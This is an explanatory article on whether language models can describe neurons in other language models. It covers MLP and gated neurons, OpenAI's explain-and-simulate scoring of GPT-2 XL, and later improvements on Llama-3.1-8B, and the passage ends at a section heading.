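# Can language models describe what their neurons represent?

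## What is a neuron in a language model, and what counts as describing it?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Training sets the billions of numbers inside it automatically, so its developers know its exact architecture but little about what any particular part has come to do. Interpretability is the field that studies what these parts do. One of its older methods is to pick a single unit of the network, called a neuron, collect the inputs that activate it most strongly, and write down what they have in common. People did this by hand, which is impractical for a network with hundreds of thousands of neurons.

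In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which they used GPT-4 to write a short description of every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. They acknowledged that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. Researchers still disagree about whether this was because GPT-4 described the neurons badly or because the neurons themselves are hard to describe. The answer depends partly on what a neuron is and what a description should say.

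### One token through one layer

Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used in much of the recent neuron research, has 32 layers. As an example, we will follow the token "eastern" in an input to this model containing the words "ski routes in the eastern Sierra".

The model begins by looking up a vector for the token, a list of 4,096 numbers. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the running sum that every layer takes its input from and adds its output to. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens (here, that the text is about skiing). The MLP block, short for multi-layer perceptron, then works on the vector of each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field,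 write the two steps as follows, leaving out a rescaling operation that matters little here:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Both blocks in each layer only add to the vector, so after 32 layers the vector for "eastern" is the original embedding plus 64 contributions. A final matrix converts that sum into scores for the next token.

The MLP block expands the vector's 4,096 numbers to 14,336, applies a nonlinear function to each of them, and compresses the result back to 4,096. The neurons are the 14,336 numbers in the middle. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) likewise defines a neuron as one hidden dimension of the MLP layer. A neuron takes a single value on each token, called its activation, and researchers say that the neuron "fires" when this value is far from zero.

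Barez and colleagues give the standard reason for singling out these numbers rather than the 4,096 in the residual stream. One could rotate the coordinates of the residual stream, rotate every matrix connected to it to match, and have a model that computes the same thing, so coordinate 1,207 of the stream has no special standing. The same can't be done to the hidden layer of the MLP, because the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. The hidden layer's axes are therefore called a privileged basis. This gives some reason to hope that a single neuron means something, but it doesn't guarantee it, since many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

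Where neurons are measured matters in practice. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for circuits, small sets of units that account for one behaviour, in this case subject-verb agreement. Circuits built from the hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the block's output, one matrix multiplication later. Some earlier comparisons of "neurons" with other units had used those output coordinates.

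### The neuron formula, and why a neuron has two sides

In GPT-2, a neuron has one input vector. Its activation is close to zero when the residual stream points away from that vector and grows when the stream points along it. Since the activation is either near zero or positive, one description per neuron is enough.

Llama and most other recent open models use gated neurons, which have two input vectors. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, give the activation of such a neuron on a text d as

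φ(d) = SiLU(w1·z) × (w2·z)

where z is the residual-stream vector on its way into the MLP block and w1 and w2 are vectors of 4,096 learned numbers. The dot product w·z measures how far z points along w. SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x)) is a smooth switch: for large positive x it returns nearly x, and for large negative x nearly zero.

The SiLU factor works as a gate, and the other factor largely determines the activation's sign. If w1·z = 3 and w2·z = 2, the activation is about 5.7. If w2·z is −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7. If w2·z is 2 but w1·z is −3, the activation is only about −0.3, because the gate has almost closed. The neuron then adds φ(d) times a third learned vector, w_out, to the residual stream. The same neuron can therefore add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers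 from Their Input-Output Functionality*.

A neuron's positive and negative activations need separate descriptions. Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce collected two sets of exemplars for every neuron: the text excerpts with the most positive activations and those with the most negative. For one neuron, the negative set was about Portland, Puget Sound and houses for sale in Kent, Washington, while the positive set included the eastern Sierra, beers from the east coast and a timestamp in US Eastern time. Choi and colleagues found that the two sides of a neuron are often related, as west and east are in this example.

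A gated neuron's positive and negative activations can correspond to different input directions. When the gate value g = w1·z is large and positive, SiLU(g) is almost g, so the activation is roughly the product of g and u = w2·z, and gu = ¼[(g + u)² − (g − u)²]. The neuron is therefore strongly positive when the input z points along w1 + w2, and strongly negative when z points along w1 − w2. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, find that these two directions are nearly at right angles, and they count every gated neuron as two units, one per sign.

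Even two descriptions may be too few for a neuron whose activation is the product of a gate and a second factor. Each factor can be positive or negative, which gives four combinations of signs, and Gerstner and Schütze built GLUScope to show examples of each. They examine a neuron in the final layer of the open model OLMo-7B whose output vector promotes the word "again". On 67.7% of tokens, its gate is positive and its other factor is negative, and the strongest of these cases tend to come before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The clearest pattern appears in the 17% of cases where both factors are negative. In these cases, "again" is often the right next word, as it is after "once", and the neuron promotes it because the product of two negatives is positive. But the gate is nearly closed, which keeps the activations small, so a list of the neuron's highest activations would miss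 them. Gerstner and Schütze chose this one neuron to inspect, so the example doesn't show how common the pattern is.

### How many there are

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) identifies GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, as the model whose neurons GPT-4 described. The layer sizes of the Llama models come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and the totals follow by multiplication.

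| Model | Layers | Neurons per layer | Neurons in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 6,400 | 307,200 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 14,336 | 458,752 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 28,672 | 2,293,760 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 126 | 53,248 | 6,709,248 |

The 8B model has 458,752 neurons, and each has two sides to describe, so a full set would contain 917,504 descriptions. Each neuron has three weight vectors containing 12,288 numbers in total, so the neurons make up about 5.6 billion of the model's 8 billion parameters. A good account of the neurons would therefore cover most of the network, but it would leave out attention.

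### Units larger than a neuron

Much of the debate is about whether to describe something other than neurons. An activation vector is the full list of numbers at one place in the model for one token, usually the 4,096 numbers of the residual stream after a layer.

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French" or "a deadline is coming up", often as a direction in the space of activation vectors. Barez and colleagues require a feature both to predict the presence of a concept and to have a causal role in the model's behaviour, while Choi and colleagues use the word for any function that turns the model's internal state into a number, which makes every neuron a feature. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that no satisfying formal definition exists yet. Researchers look at directions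 because of the superposition hypothesis, which is that models store more features than they have neurons by letting the directions overlap.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network that tries to recover such directions. It learns a large dictionary of directions d1, d2, d3 and so on, and rewrites each activation vector h as

h ≈ z1·d1 + z2·d2 + z3·d3 + …

with nearly all of the coefficients z equal to zero. Training penalises two things, the error of the reconstruction and the total size of the coefficients. The dictionary is much larger than the vector: one public set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B has about 131,000 entries per layer, 32 times the width of the residual stream. No one tells the SAE what its entries should mean. An SAE feature therefore arrives without a label, just as a neuron does, and somebody or something has to write one.

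Steering means deliberately changing a model's activations and observing how the output changes. Researchers typically add a multiple of some direction to the residual stream while the model runs. Barez and colleagues mention a direction that pushes a model towards refusing requests when added and away from refusing when subtracted. They warn that finding one such direction does not show that it is the model's only representation of refusal.

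### What makes a neuron fire and what its firing does

OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might be raising the probability that the next word starts with a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. "Fires on full stops" is correct in both cases, so it doesn't show which one the neuron does. The 2023 descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons all described the input and left out the neurons' effects.

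Two gated neurons can respond to the same inputs and have opposite effects. Gerstner and Schütze compared the input and output vectors of neurons in 12 models. What they call enrichment neurons respond to a direction in the residual stream and add more of it, while depletion neurons respond to a direction and subtract it. If an enrichment neuron and a depletion neuron both fire when the model is leaning towards "review" as the next word, their exemplars could be identical, yet the first makes "review" more likely and the second makes it less likely. In all 12 models, the early and middle layers tend towards enrichment and the last layers towards depletion, so the effect that goes with a given input description can depend on the neuron's layer.

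Sharkey and colleagues would like a description of a neuron to cover both the causes and the effects of its firing. Researchers can find out when a neuron fires by running text through the model and recording activations. They can examine w_out to see how the firing directly affects the output, but this misses its effects through later layers. To include those, they have to intervene by setting the activation to another value and comparing outputs. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* has one test for causes and one for effects. The first checks whether the neuron fires on all and only the texts that the description covers, and the second checks whether the concept influences the model's behaviour through that neuron.

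### Three ways for a model to "describe its neurons"

The phrase covers three rather different activities, and people slide between them.

Bills and colleagues, and later Choi and colleagues, used one model, the explainer, to describe neurons in another, the subject model. The explainer cannot inspect the subject model's internals. It receives exemplars with the neuron's activations marked on them and looks for what they share, as a human annotator would. When GPT-4 describes neurons in GPT-2 XL, it has no special knowledge of that model. The descriptions therefore don't draw on self-knowledge, and their quality depends on the exemplars and on how well the explainer spots patterns.

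A model can also take in the activation vector itself. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) defines an activation oracle as a language model trained to accept another model's hidden states and answer questions about them in plain language. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), the prompt contains a layer number, a question and a row of placeholder tokens, and the researchers insert the subject model's vectors at the placeholders. The oracle's answer usually concerns one point in one text, whereas a neuron description is supposed to hold for all texts.

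That difference is not absolute, because one can also insert a direction that belongs to no particular text. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) fed SAE features to an explainer model as if each were a word, and trained it to describe the inputs that activate each one. For a direction that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names". Li and colleagues also found that a copy of the subject model generally learns this task better than a different model, even a more capable one. That looks like a step towards self-knowledge, although they note that the copy is no longer strictly the same model after fine-tuning.

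The third activity is introspection, which means asking a model what is going on inside it, with no external reader. *Latent Introspection* (2026) sets a usable standard: the report must be accurate, depend causally on the internal state, and be something an outsider without special access could not produce. Fluent talk about one's own thoughts does not meet this standard, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such talk from models is often an illusion. That paper tests for introspection by injecting the vector for a known concept into a model's activations and then asking whether the model notices anything. The model sometimes names the concept. *Latent Introspection* injected one of nine concepts early in a conversation, removed it, and then asked the model about it. The model's output probabilities carried up to 1.66 bits of information about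 which concept had been injected, 52% of the maximum.

Other tests have had negative results. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which models judged their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is, no better than they judged that of other models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, calls the overall evidence mixed. Even the positive results don't show that models can describe their neurons. The injected vectors stand for whole concepts, and recognising one is much easier than saying what neuron 8,883 in layer 31 responds to.

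## How does one language model describe another's neurons?

The standard procedure for describing one language model's neurons with another comes from Bills and colleagues at OpenAI. Nick Cammarata proposed asking GPT-4 to explain neurons, and William Saunders devised a way to score the explanations without a human judge. A separate run of GPT-4 uses only the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron will fire on each token of a new text. The score measures how closely these predictions track the real activations.

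### Descriptions before GPT-4

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) traces the automatic description of neurons to image models. Network Dissection, a method from 2017, compared the parts of an image that activated a neuron with regions that people had already labelled, so it could only choose from a fixed list of concepts. MILAN, from 2022, wrote free-form phrases. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of class notes, explains that MILAN looks for the phrase with the highest mutual information with the image regions that activate the neuron. A phrase scores well if it fits those regions much better than it fits images in general, so vague phrases like "an object" score poorly.

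People used to have to examine neurons in language models mostly by hand. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) note in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* that many earlier methods for text either needed manual work or could detect only simple things such as single tokens. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes OpenAI's explanation step as similar to MILAN and its scoring step as new.

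### Showing GPT-4 the exemplars

OpenAI began by running text through GPT-2 XL and recording every neuron's activation on every token. According to Lee and colleagues, the text was 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from the model's training data (3.84 million tokens), and the five excerpts with the highest activations for each neuron became its exemplars. Atkinson and Feucht instead report 50,000 excerpts and the top 20 for each neuron. The two exemplar counts could both be right, since OpenAI may have collected 20 excerpts and used only five as exemplars. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which adapted OpenAI's protocol, collected the top 20 excerpts, showed GPT-4 five of them and kept another five for the test.

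The top-activating excerpts led to better explanations than random ones did. Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024), in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, report that showing GPT-4 more top excerpts hardly raised the explanations' scores, and that including excerpts with weaker activations lowered the scores. They still object to using only the top excerpts, because this hides the variety of tokens that a neuron responds to.

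OpenAI converted each neuron's activations before giving them to GPT-4. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), it set negative values to zero, scaled the positive values to run from 0 to 10, and turned them into whole numbers. If a neuron's highest activation is 4.0, an activation of 2.0 becomes a 5. Dropping the negative values loses little information in GPT-2, but in Llama it would hide the negative activations of every gated neuron.

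The prompt lists each excerpt one token per line, with the token's activation beside it, and includes a few worked examples from other neurons. For a neuron that is active on fewer than a fifth of the tokens, it also gives a list of only the tokens with nonzero activations, because the pattern is hard to spot among long runs of zeros. Lee and colleagues found that the average prompt was 2,338 tokens long and that the numbers between all the words made it hard for a person to read. GPT-4 replies with a short phrase describing what the neuron fires on. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* gives the example of references to "movies, characters, and entertainment".

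### Predicting activations from the explanation

The simulator is also GPT-4, but its prompt contains only the explanation and a new text, with no activations. For each token, it assigns a probability to every whole number from 0 to 10, and the prediction is the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities. For example, if the simulator puts 70% on 0 and 30% on 10, the prediction is 3.

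Outside researchers couldn't copy this step exactly, because OpenAI's public interface didn't provide GPT-4's probabilities. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and Lee and colleagues used versions of GPT-3.5 as the simulator instead. Researchers still use simulation, mostly for SAE features. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) asks Google's Gemini Flash for a list of numbers between 0 and 10 and uses them as written.

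An explanation could predict a neuron well through odd wording that GPT-4 can use but people can't understand. Atkinson and Feucht report that OpenAI checked for this by asking people which explanations they preferred, and that people preferred the ones with higher scores.

### A score worked by hand

Let a be the true activation on a token and p the predicted one, with ā and p̄ as their averages over all tokens. The simulation score is the correlation between the two:

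r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

According to Chen, OpenAI's released code uses this formula, with the sums taken over the tokens of all the test excerpts together. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

For example, a neuron might fire on two of the six tokens in a text and have two descriptions, one narrow and one broad. Given the narrow description, the simulator predicts activity on the right two tokens, though not in the right proportion. Given the broad one, it also predicts a 10 on the third token, where the neuron is silent. This could happen if the neuron responds to the word "east" and the broad description covers all compass directions.

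| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Token 6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | |
| Narrow description | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Broad description | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.45 |

For the narrow description, the true activations average 2.33 and the predictions average 2. Multiplying each token's two deviations from these averages and adding the products gives 64. The squared deviations sum to 67.3 for the true activations and 80 for the predictions, so the score is 64 / √(67.3 × 80), or 0.87. For the broad description, the same steps give 40.7 / √(67.3 × 123.3), or 0.45, which is about half the narrow description's score because of one false alarm in six tokens.

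Correlation does not depend on scale, so halving the narrow prediction to (0, 5, 0, 0, 1, 0) still gives a score of 0.87. Predicting 10 on the first token and 0 on the rest would give a score of about −0.31.

The score also depends on the rest of the text. Suppose the six tokens belong to a 64-token excerpt, the neuron does not activate on the other 58, and both descriptions correctly predict zero there. The narrow description now scores 0.90 and the broad one 0.63. The broad description makes the same mistake as before, but the mistake counts for less because the other 58 tokens are easy to predict. If the excerpt did not contain the misleading third token, the two descriptions would get the same score.

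### Choosing the test text

OpenAI usually computed the score on ten excerpts, or 640 tokens. As *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* explains, five of these contain some of the neuron's highest activations and five are random. OpenAI also computed scores on random excerpts alone, which better represent ordinary text, but many neurons fire too rarely for this to work. If a neuron fires on one token in 100,000, there is about a 0.3% chance that five random excerpts will contain such a token. If they don't, every true activation is zero and the correlation is undefined.

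Mixing top and random excerpts solves this problem but makes part of the test easier, because the simulator can raise its score a lot just by telling the two kinds of excerpt apart. Chen calculated the score of a predictor that knew each excerpt's true average activation but nothing about the individual tokens. Across 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, this predictor would average 0.288, while GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.160.

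Correlation also says nothing about whether the errors in a prediction affect GPT-2 XL's behaviour. OpenAI had a second, more expensive test for this, called ablation scoring. It replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the model runs, and measures how much the model's output probabilities change. It then does the same with the neuron's average activation in place of the simulated values:

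ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the average activation)

The changes are Jensen–Shannon divergences, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. If the simulated activations shift the output by 0.02 and the average activation shifts it by 0.08, the score is 0.75. A score of 0 means the simulated activations did no better than the average activation. Atkinson and Feucht report that OpenAI found correlation to be a reasonable proxy for this test and mostly used correlation because it took less compute.

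Even the cheaper test was expensive, because the simulator has to make a prediction for every token. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, estimates that explaining and scoring 1.5 million SAE features with the earlier methods would have cost about $200,000, or 13 cents per feature.

### The results for GPT-2 XL

Pichat and colleagues give the average score over all the neurons as 0.15, and later samples have come out close to that.

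| Neurons | Explainer | Simulator | Average score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 307,200 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.15 | Pichat and colleagues |
| Sample of 400 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.160 | Chen |
| 480 at random, 10 per layer | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 0.121 | Lee and colleagues |
| 960 at random, 20 per layer | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 0.096 | Lee and colleagues |

OpenAI counted over 1,000 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8, which it took to mean that the explanation covers most of what the neuron does when highly active. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* counts about 1,700, which is still only 0.6% of the neurons. The best-explained neurons are mostly in the early layers, and OpenAI said most of them are not very interesting.

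The more interesting neurons tend to depend on context. To find them, OpenAI built a lookup table for each neuron, listing its average activation on each possible token, and searched for neurons that the table predicted poorly compared with an explanation. This turned up neurons for similes. Pichat and colleagues list several others from the project:

- a neuron for "had" in hypothetical statements, where things could have gone differently
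- a neuron for "together" when it follows "get"
- a neuron that fires when a sequence breaks its pattern, as in 1, 2, 3, 5
- a neuron that fires when the next word is likely to be "from"

Many explanations were too broad. Leo Gao, one of the researchers, first noticed this and found the best-known case, a neuron that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), a later paper from OpenAI, points out that an explanation covering every use of "stop" still gets a high score for this neuron. The same thing happens in the worked example when the test text lacks the misleading token. Other researchers have since tested directly whether high-scoring explanations are true.

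OpenAI released the explanations, the scores and samples of each neuron's activations, and much of the later research relies on them. The data contain a small error because OpenAI ran the GPT-2 models with a slightly different version of GELU, their nonlinear function, from the one used to train them. OpenAI announced this in August 2023. According to the release notes, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, activations in GPT-2 Small were off by a median of 0.009, and by 0.17 at the 99.9th percentile. OpenAI said the model behaved very similarly with either version.

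### Why the scores were low

A low score can mean that the explanation is bad, that the simulator misapplied a good explanation, or that no short explanation of the neuron exists. OpenAI found some evidence for each.

GPT-4's limits as an explainer were part of the problem. OpenAI also paid contractors to write explanations, and theirs scored higher than GPT-4's. Average scores also rose, though slowly, as the explainer became more capable. But Pichat and colleagues report that the contractors' explanations scored poorly too, so an explainer as good as the contractors would still have left most of the neurons without a good description.

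It is harder to tell how much the simulator lowered the scores. Larger simulators did better, but even GPT-4 fell short of human simulators. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the simulator can make a large difference. They took neurons with scores above 0.35 in OpenAI's data and had GPT-4 explain them again with OpenAI's original prompt. With GPT-3.5 as the simulator, the average score was only 0.23. Some of this drop is expected, because neurons picked for their high scores tend to score lower when measured again. Yet when five of the researchers rated explanations of neurons from this group, without knowing which prompt had produced them, the original prompt's explanations averaged 4.4 out of 5. The raters were looking at displays of the neurons' activations, however, and an explanation can fit a display of strong activations without predicting the rest.

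OpenAI tested the explainer separately with "neuron puzzles", made-up activation patterns with a known correct description, so a wrong answer must be the explainer's error. Lee and colleagues' experiments used only 19 puzzles, too few to establish clear differences between prompts.

OpenAI's main explanation for the low scores was that a neuron's behaviour may be too complex for the short descriptions it had asked for. The neuron might be polysemantic, or it might represent a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for. A longer description could list the several things that a polysemantic neuron responds to, but it won't help with a concept that has no name.

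The scores also fell sharply as the subject model grew. OpenAI suggested that this might be because later layers are harder to explain, and in GPT-2 XL the scores do decline with depth. The trend was discouraging because OpenAI eventually wanted to use the method to check its largest models for signs of dishonesty, and those are much larger than GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

OpenAI also acknowledged that an explanation describes a correlation between text and activations but not the mechanism that produces it. Even a high-scoring explanation could therefore fail on text unlike the training data.

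### Early attempts to raise the scores

OpenAI raised the scores somewhat by having GPT-4 revise its explanations. GPT-4 generated texts that might contradict an explanation, the researchers ran them through the subject model to get the real activations, and GPT-4 then rewrote the explanation based on the results. For the "don't stop" neuron, a useful text would contain "bus stop". The neuron wouldn't fire there, which would show that "the word stop" is too broad an explanation. Top exemplars can't reveal this mistake because they include only cases where the neuron fires. Later work has raised the scores further with better explainers.

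Changing the subject model also helped. Neurons received higher scores in new models that OpenAI trained with different activation functions (the nonlinear functions that produce each neuron's output), including one designed to make activity sparser. How easily GPT-4 can describe a neuron therefore depends partly on how the subject model was built, but training a new model doesn't help explain one that already exists.

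The largest gain came from explaining directions in the MLP block's hidden layer instead of single neurons. OpenAI searched for directions that would be easier to explain than the neurons' own axes. The search starts from a random direction, and GPT-4 explains it and simulates its activations as it would for a neuron. An optimiser then holds the simulated activations fixed and turns the direction slightly so that its real activations correlate better with them. GPT-4 explains the new direction, and the cycle repeats.

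In layer 10, the directions found this way scored 0.718 on average, while the layer's neurons averaged 0.147. Atkinson and Feucht note that 0.718 is higher than the scores of about 98.5% of neurons. The comparison is biased towards the directions, because they were optimised for this score and the neurons were not. The result shows that the layer contains directions that GPT-4 can describe well, but not that GPT-2 XL uses them.

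## How far do better explainers improve the descriptions?

Human contractors wrote higher-scoring explanations than GPT-4 did in 2023, so a better explainer could raise the scores. Researchers have since simplified the explainer's prompt, given it many attempts at each neuron and trained it on the best ones. The resulting descriptions score slightly higher than a human expert's from the same exemplars. But both the expert and the explainer fall well short of a perfect score, and they tend to do badly on the same neurons.

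### Simpler prompts

OpenAI's prompt put a number beside every token, which made it about four times as long as the text alone. Lee and colleagues tried four simpler formats. One, called Summary, shows the excerpt as ordinary text and then lists the tokens that activated the neuron most. Another puts square brackets around those tokens in the text, and the other two combine these ideas. The new prompts averaged between 886 and 1,360 tokens, compared with 2,338 for OpenAI's.

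For neurons chosen at random from GPT-2 XL, with GPT-3.5 as the simulator, the average scores were:

| Explainer | OpenAI's prompt | Summary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.096 | 0.125 |
| GPT-4 | 0.121 | 0.124 |

The simpler Summary prompt clearly helped GPT-3.5 but made no significant difference to GPT-4. Human ratings show the same pattern. On a scale of 1 to 5, the ratings of GPT-3.5's explanations rose from 3.5 to 4.3, while those of GPT-4's stayed at 4.4.

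With a readable prompt, the weaker model scored as well as GPT-4. If the explainer had been the main obstacle, GPT-4 should still have scored higher. Either the GPT-3.5 simulator or the neurons themselves, which were the same for both explainers, probably limited both scores to about 0.12.

### Twenty-five attempts per description

Choi and colleagues made larger changes to the procedure and applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of the 8B model. They collected exemplars from a million chatbot conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text. They split this text into three equal parts, using one to write descriptions, another to choose among them and the last to test the chosen descriptions.

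The explainer was GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. Its prompt contained one worked example from OpenAI's neuron puzzles and 10 to 20 exemplars. The exemplars had double curly brackets around the most active tokens instead of activation values. The researchers asked for many descriptions of each neuron, changing the exemplars and the worked example each time so that the answers would vary.

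An explainer often needs more than one attempt to describe a neuron well, as with neuron 8,883 in layer 31. This neuron's strongest positive activations come from a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a Russian message about data sets, a software bug report and an Italian sentence about black holes. Two of the explainer's five sampled descriptions were vague references to technical terms or documentation, and scored 0.04 and 0.01. A third, about stability and reliability, scored 0.08, and a fourth, about capital letters such as "A" and "B", scored 0.28. The fifth listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", along with a Cyrillic equivalent, and scored 0.86. The neuron responds to a spelling, which is hard to notice in texts on unrelated subjects.

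Choosing the best description requires scoring all the candidates, and OpenAI's method of prompting a large model to simulate each neuron was too slow for that. Choi and colleagues instead fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a simulator. Ideally, it would learn from accurate descriptions, but they needed a simulator to identify those. So they trained a first version on randomly chosen descriptions, used it to pick the best descriptions for another 2,000 neurons, and trained the final simulator on those.

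In the last step, distillation, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write 50 descriptions for each side of 2,000 neurons, kept the top-scoring ones and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to produce descriptions like them. The distilled explainer then wrote 25 descriptions for each side of all 458,752 neurons. Transluce released the top-scoring descriptions as a database and uses them in its interface for inspecting and steering the model.

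Writing the descriptions cost $15,951 in fees to OpenAI, and scoring them cost $5,174 in computing time. Together, that comes to about $0.046 per neuron, or under a tenth of a cent for each of the roughly 23 million attempts. Choi and colleagues also trained an 8B Llama explainer on the database's descriptions of 8,000 neurons. It scored slightly higher than the GPT-4o-mini explainer it learned from, so describing neurons doesn't require a large model.

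### The comparison with a human expert

Four experts in the field first wrote descriptions of a few neurons. The one whose descriptions scored best, a member of the research team, then described one side of each of 100 randomly chosen neurons. This expert saw the same exemplars as the explainer and could check a description's score and revise it. The expert wrote about three descriptions per neuron, and the work took six hours.

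The researchers scored the expert's best description and the machine's best description on text that had played no part in choosing either.

| Simulator | Distilled GPT-4o-mini | Human expert | Neurons on which the machine scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Prompted Llama-3.1-70B | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The fine-tuned simulator had learned from machine-written descriptions, so it might have come to rely on wording that means little to a person. The second simulator, a prompted 70B model, guards against this bias because it had no such training. The machine-written descriptions still scored higher with it, though less clearly (p = 0.02).

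GPT-4o-mini had 25 attempts at each neuron and the expert had three, and a difference of 0.06 can come from small choices of wording, so its higher score doesn't show that it understands neurons better than an expert does. For example, for a neuron that responds to reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems by trial and error, both descriptions name the topic and list a few typical terms, but GPT-4o-mini's scored 0.83 and the expert's scored 0.74.

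Under either simulator, the machine and the expert usually scored well or badly on the same neurons. A careful person with the same exemplars therefore couldn't have fixed most of the bad descriptions. Those failures must come from the exemplars, the short format, the simulator or the neuron, which were the same for both.

### Diminishing returns from more attempts

Choi and colleagues measured how the average score of the best description grows with the number of attempts, k. For the original GPT-4o-mini, the scores closely followed a power law that levels off, which has the general form

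s(k) = s_max − b·k^(−c)

where s_max is the ceiling, b is the gap between the ceiling and the score of a single attempt, and c sets how fast the gap closes. With made-up values of s_max = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.5, one attempt would score 0.30, four would score 0.45, 25 would score 0.54 and 100 would score 0.57. The researchers fitted their curve to the results for up to 25 attempts, and it correctly predicted the results for 26 to 50.

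Distillation somewhat raises the best score an explainer reaches in a given number of attempts. The original GPT-4o-mini would need about 150 attempts to match the score that the distilled version gets with 50. The second distillation, into the 8B Llama model, raised the best score again, but by much less.

A small part of the gain from extra attempts is luck. When 25 descriptions are scored on the same 25 excerpts, the one with the highest score may happen to suit those excerpts. On 100 neurons, the top descriptions' scores on the selection text and on fresh text differed by 0.04 on average, and the fresh-text scores were often lower. The 0.61 in the comparison with the expert comes from fresh text, but the power law uses the selection scores.

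Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the explainer writes out intermediate steps before answering, lowered description scores on 2,000 random neurons. Choi and colleagues suspect that it made the explainer's attempts too similar to one another, leaving less to choose from. They offer the same explanation for why adding more worked examples to the prompt also lowered scores. But extra examples lowered scores even when the explainer made only one attempt, where variety can't matter, so there must also be another cause. The chain-of-thought test used a small 2024 model following a fixed template, so it is weak evidence about newer models trained to reason at length.

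### Why 0.61 is not four times better than 0.15

Almost everything else changed along with the explainer, so the difference between the 0.61 and the 2023 average of 0.15 doesn't show how much the explainer helped.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Choi and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject model | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Neurons averaged | All 307,200 | 100 at random, one side each |
| Simulator | GPT-4, prompted | Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned for the task |
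| Source of the text | Web pages | Chatbot conversations and web pages |
| Test excerpts per neuron | 5 top, 5 random | 20 top, 5 random |
| Description scored | A single explanation | The best of 25 |

The simulator's effect is the easiest to isolate because the same 100 machine-written descriptions were scored with two simulators. Their average score was 0.61 with the fine-tuned simulator and 0.38 with the prompted one. This difference of 0.23 is larger than the 2023 average score.

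The choice of text also affects the score. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* scored descriptions of SAE features in Pythia-160M, a small open model, on four collections of text: two general web collections, Wikipedia and computer code. The average simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across the collections. This difference of 0.14 is more than twice the gap between the explainer and the human expert.

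Choi and colleagues also tried OpenAI's old prompt format in their own procedure. It scored lower than highlighting under both simulators, but still above OpenAI's average. Some of the rise in scores since 2023 therefore comes from something other than how the exemplars are presented to the explainer. Their results show that an explainer can now do at least as well as a person, but because they worked only on Llama, we can't tell how much of the 2023 failure was due to GPT-4. A clean test of that would use the new explainer on GPT-2 XL and score its descriptions with the old simulator on the old text.

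### The layers where scores stay low

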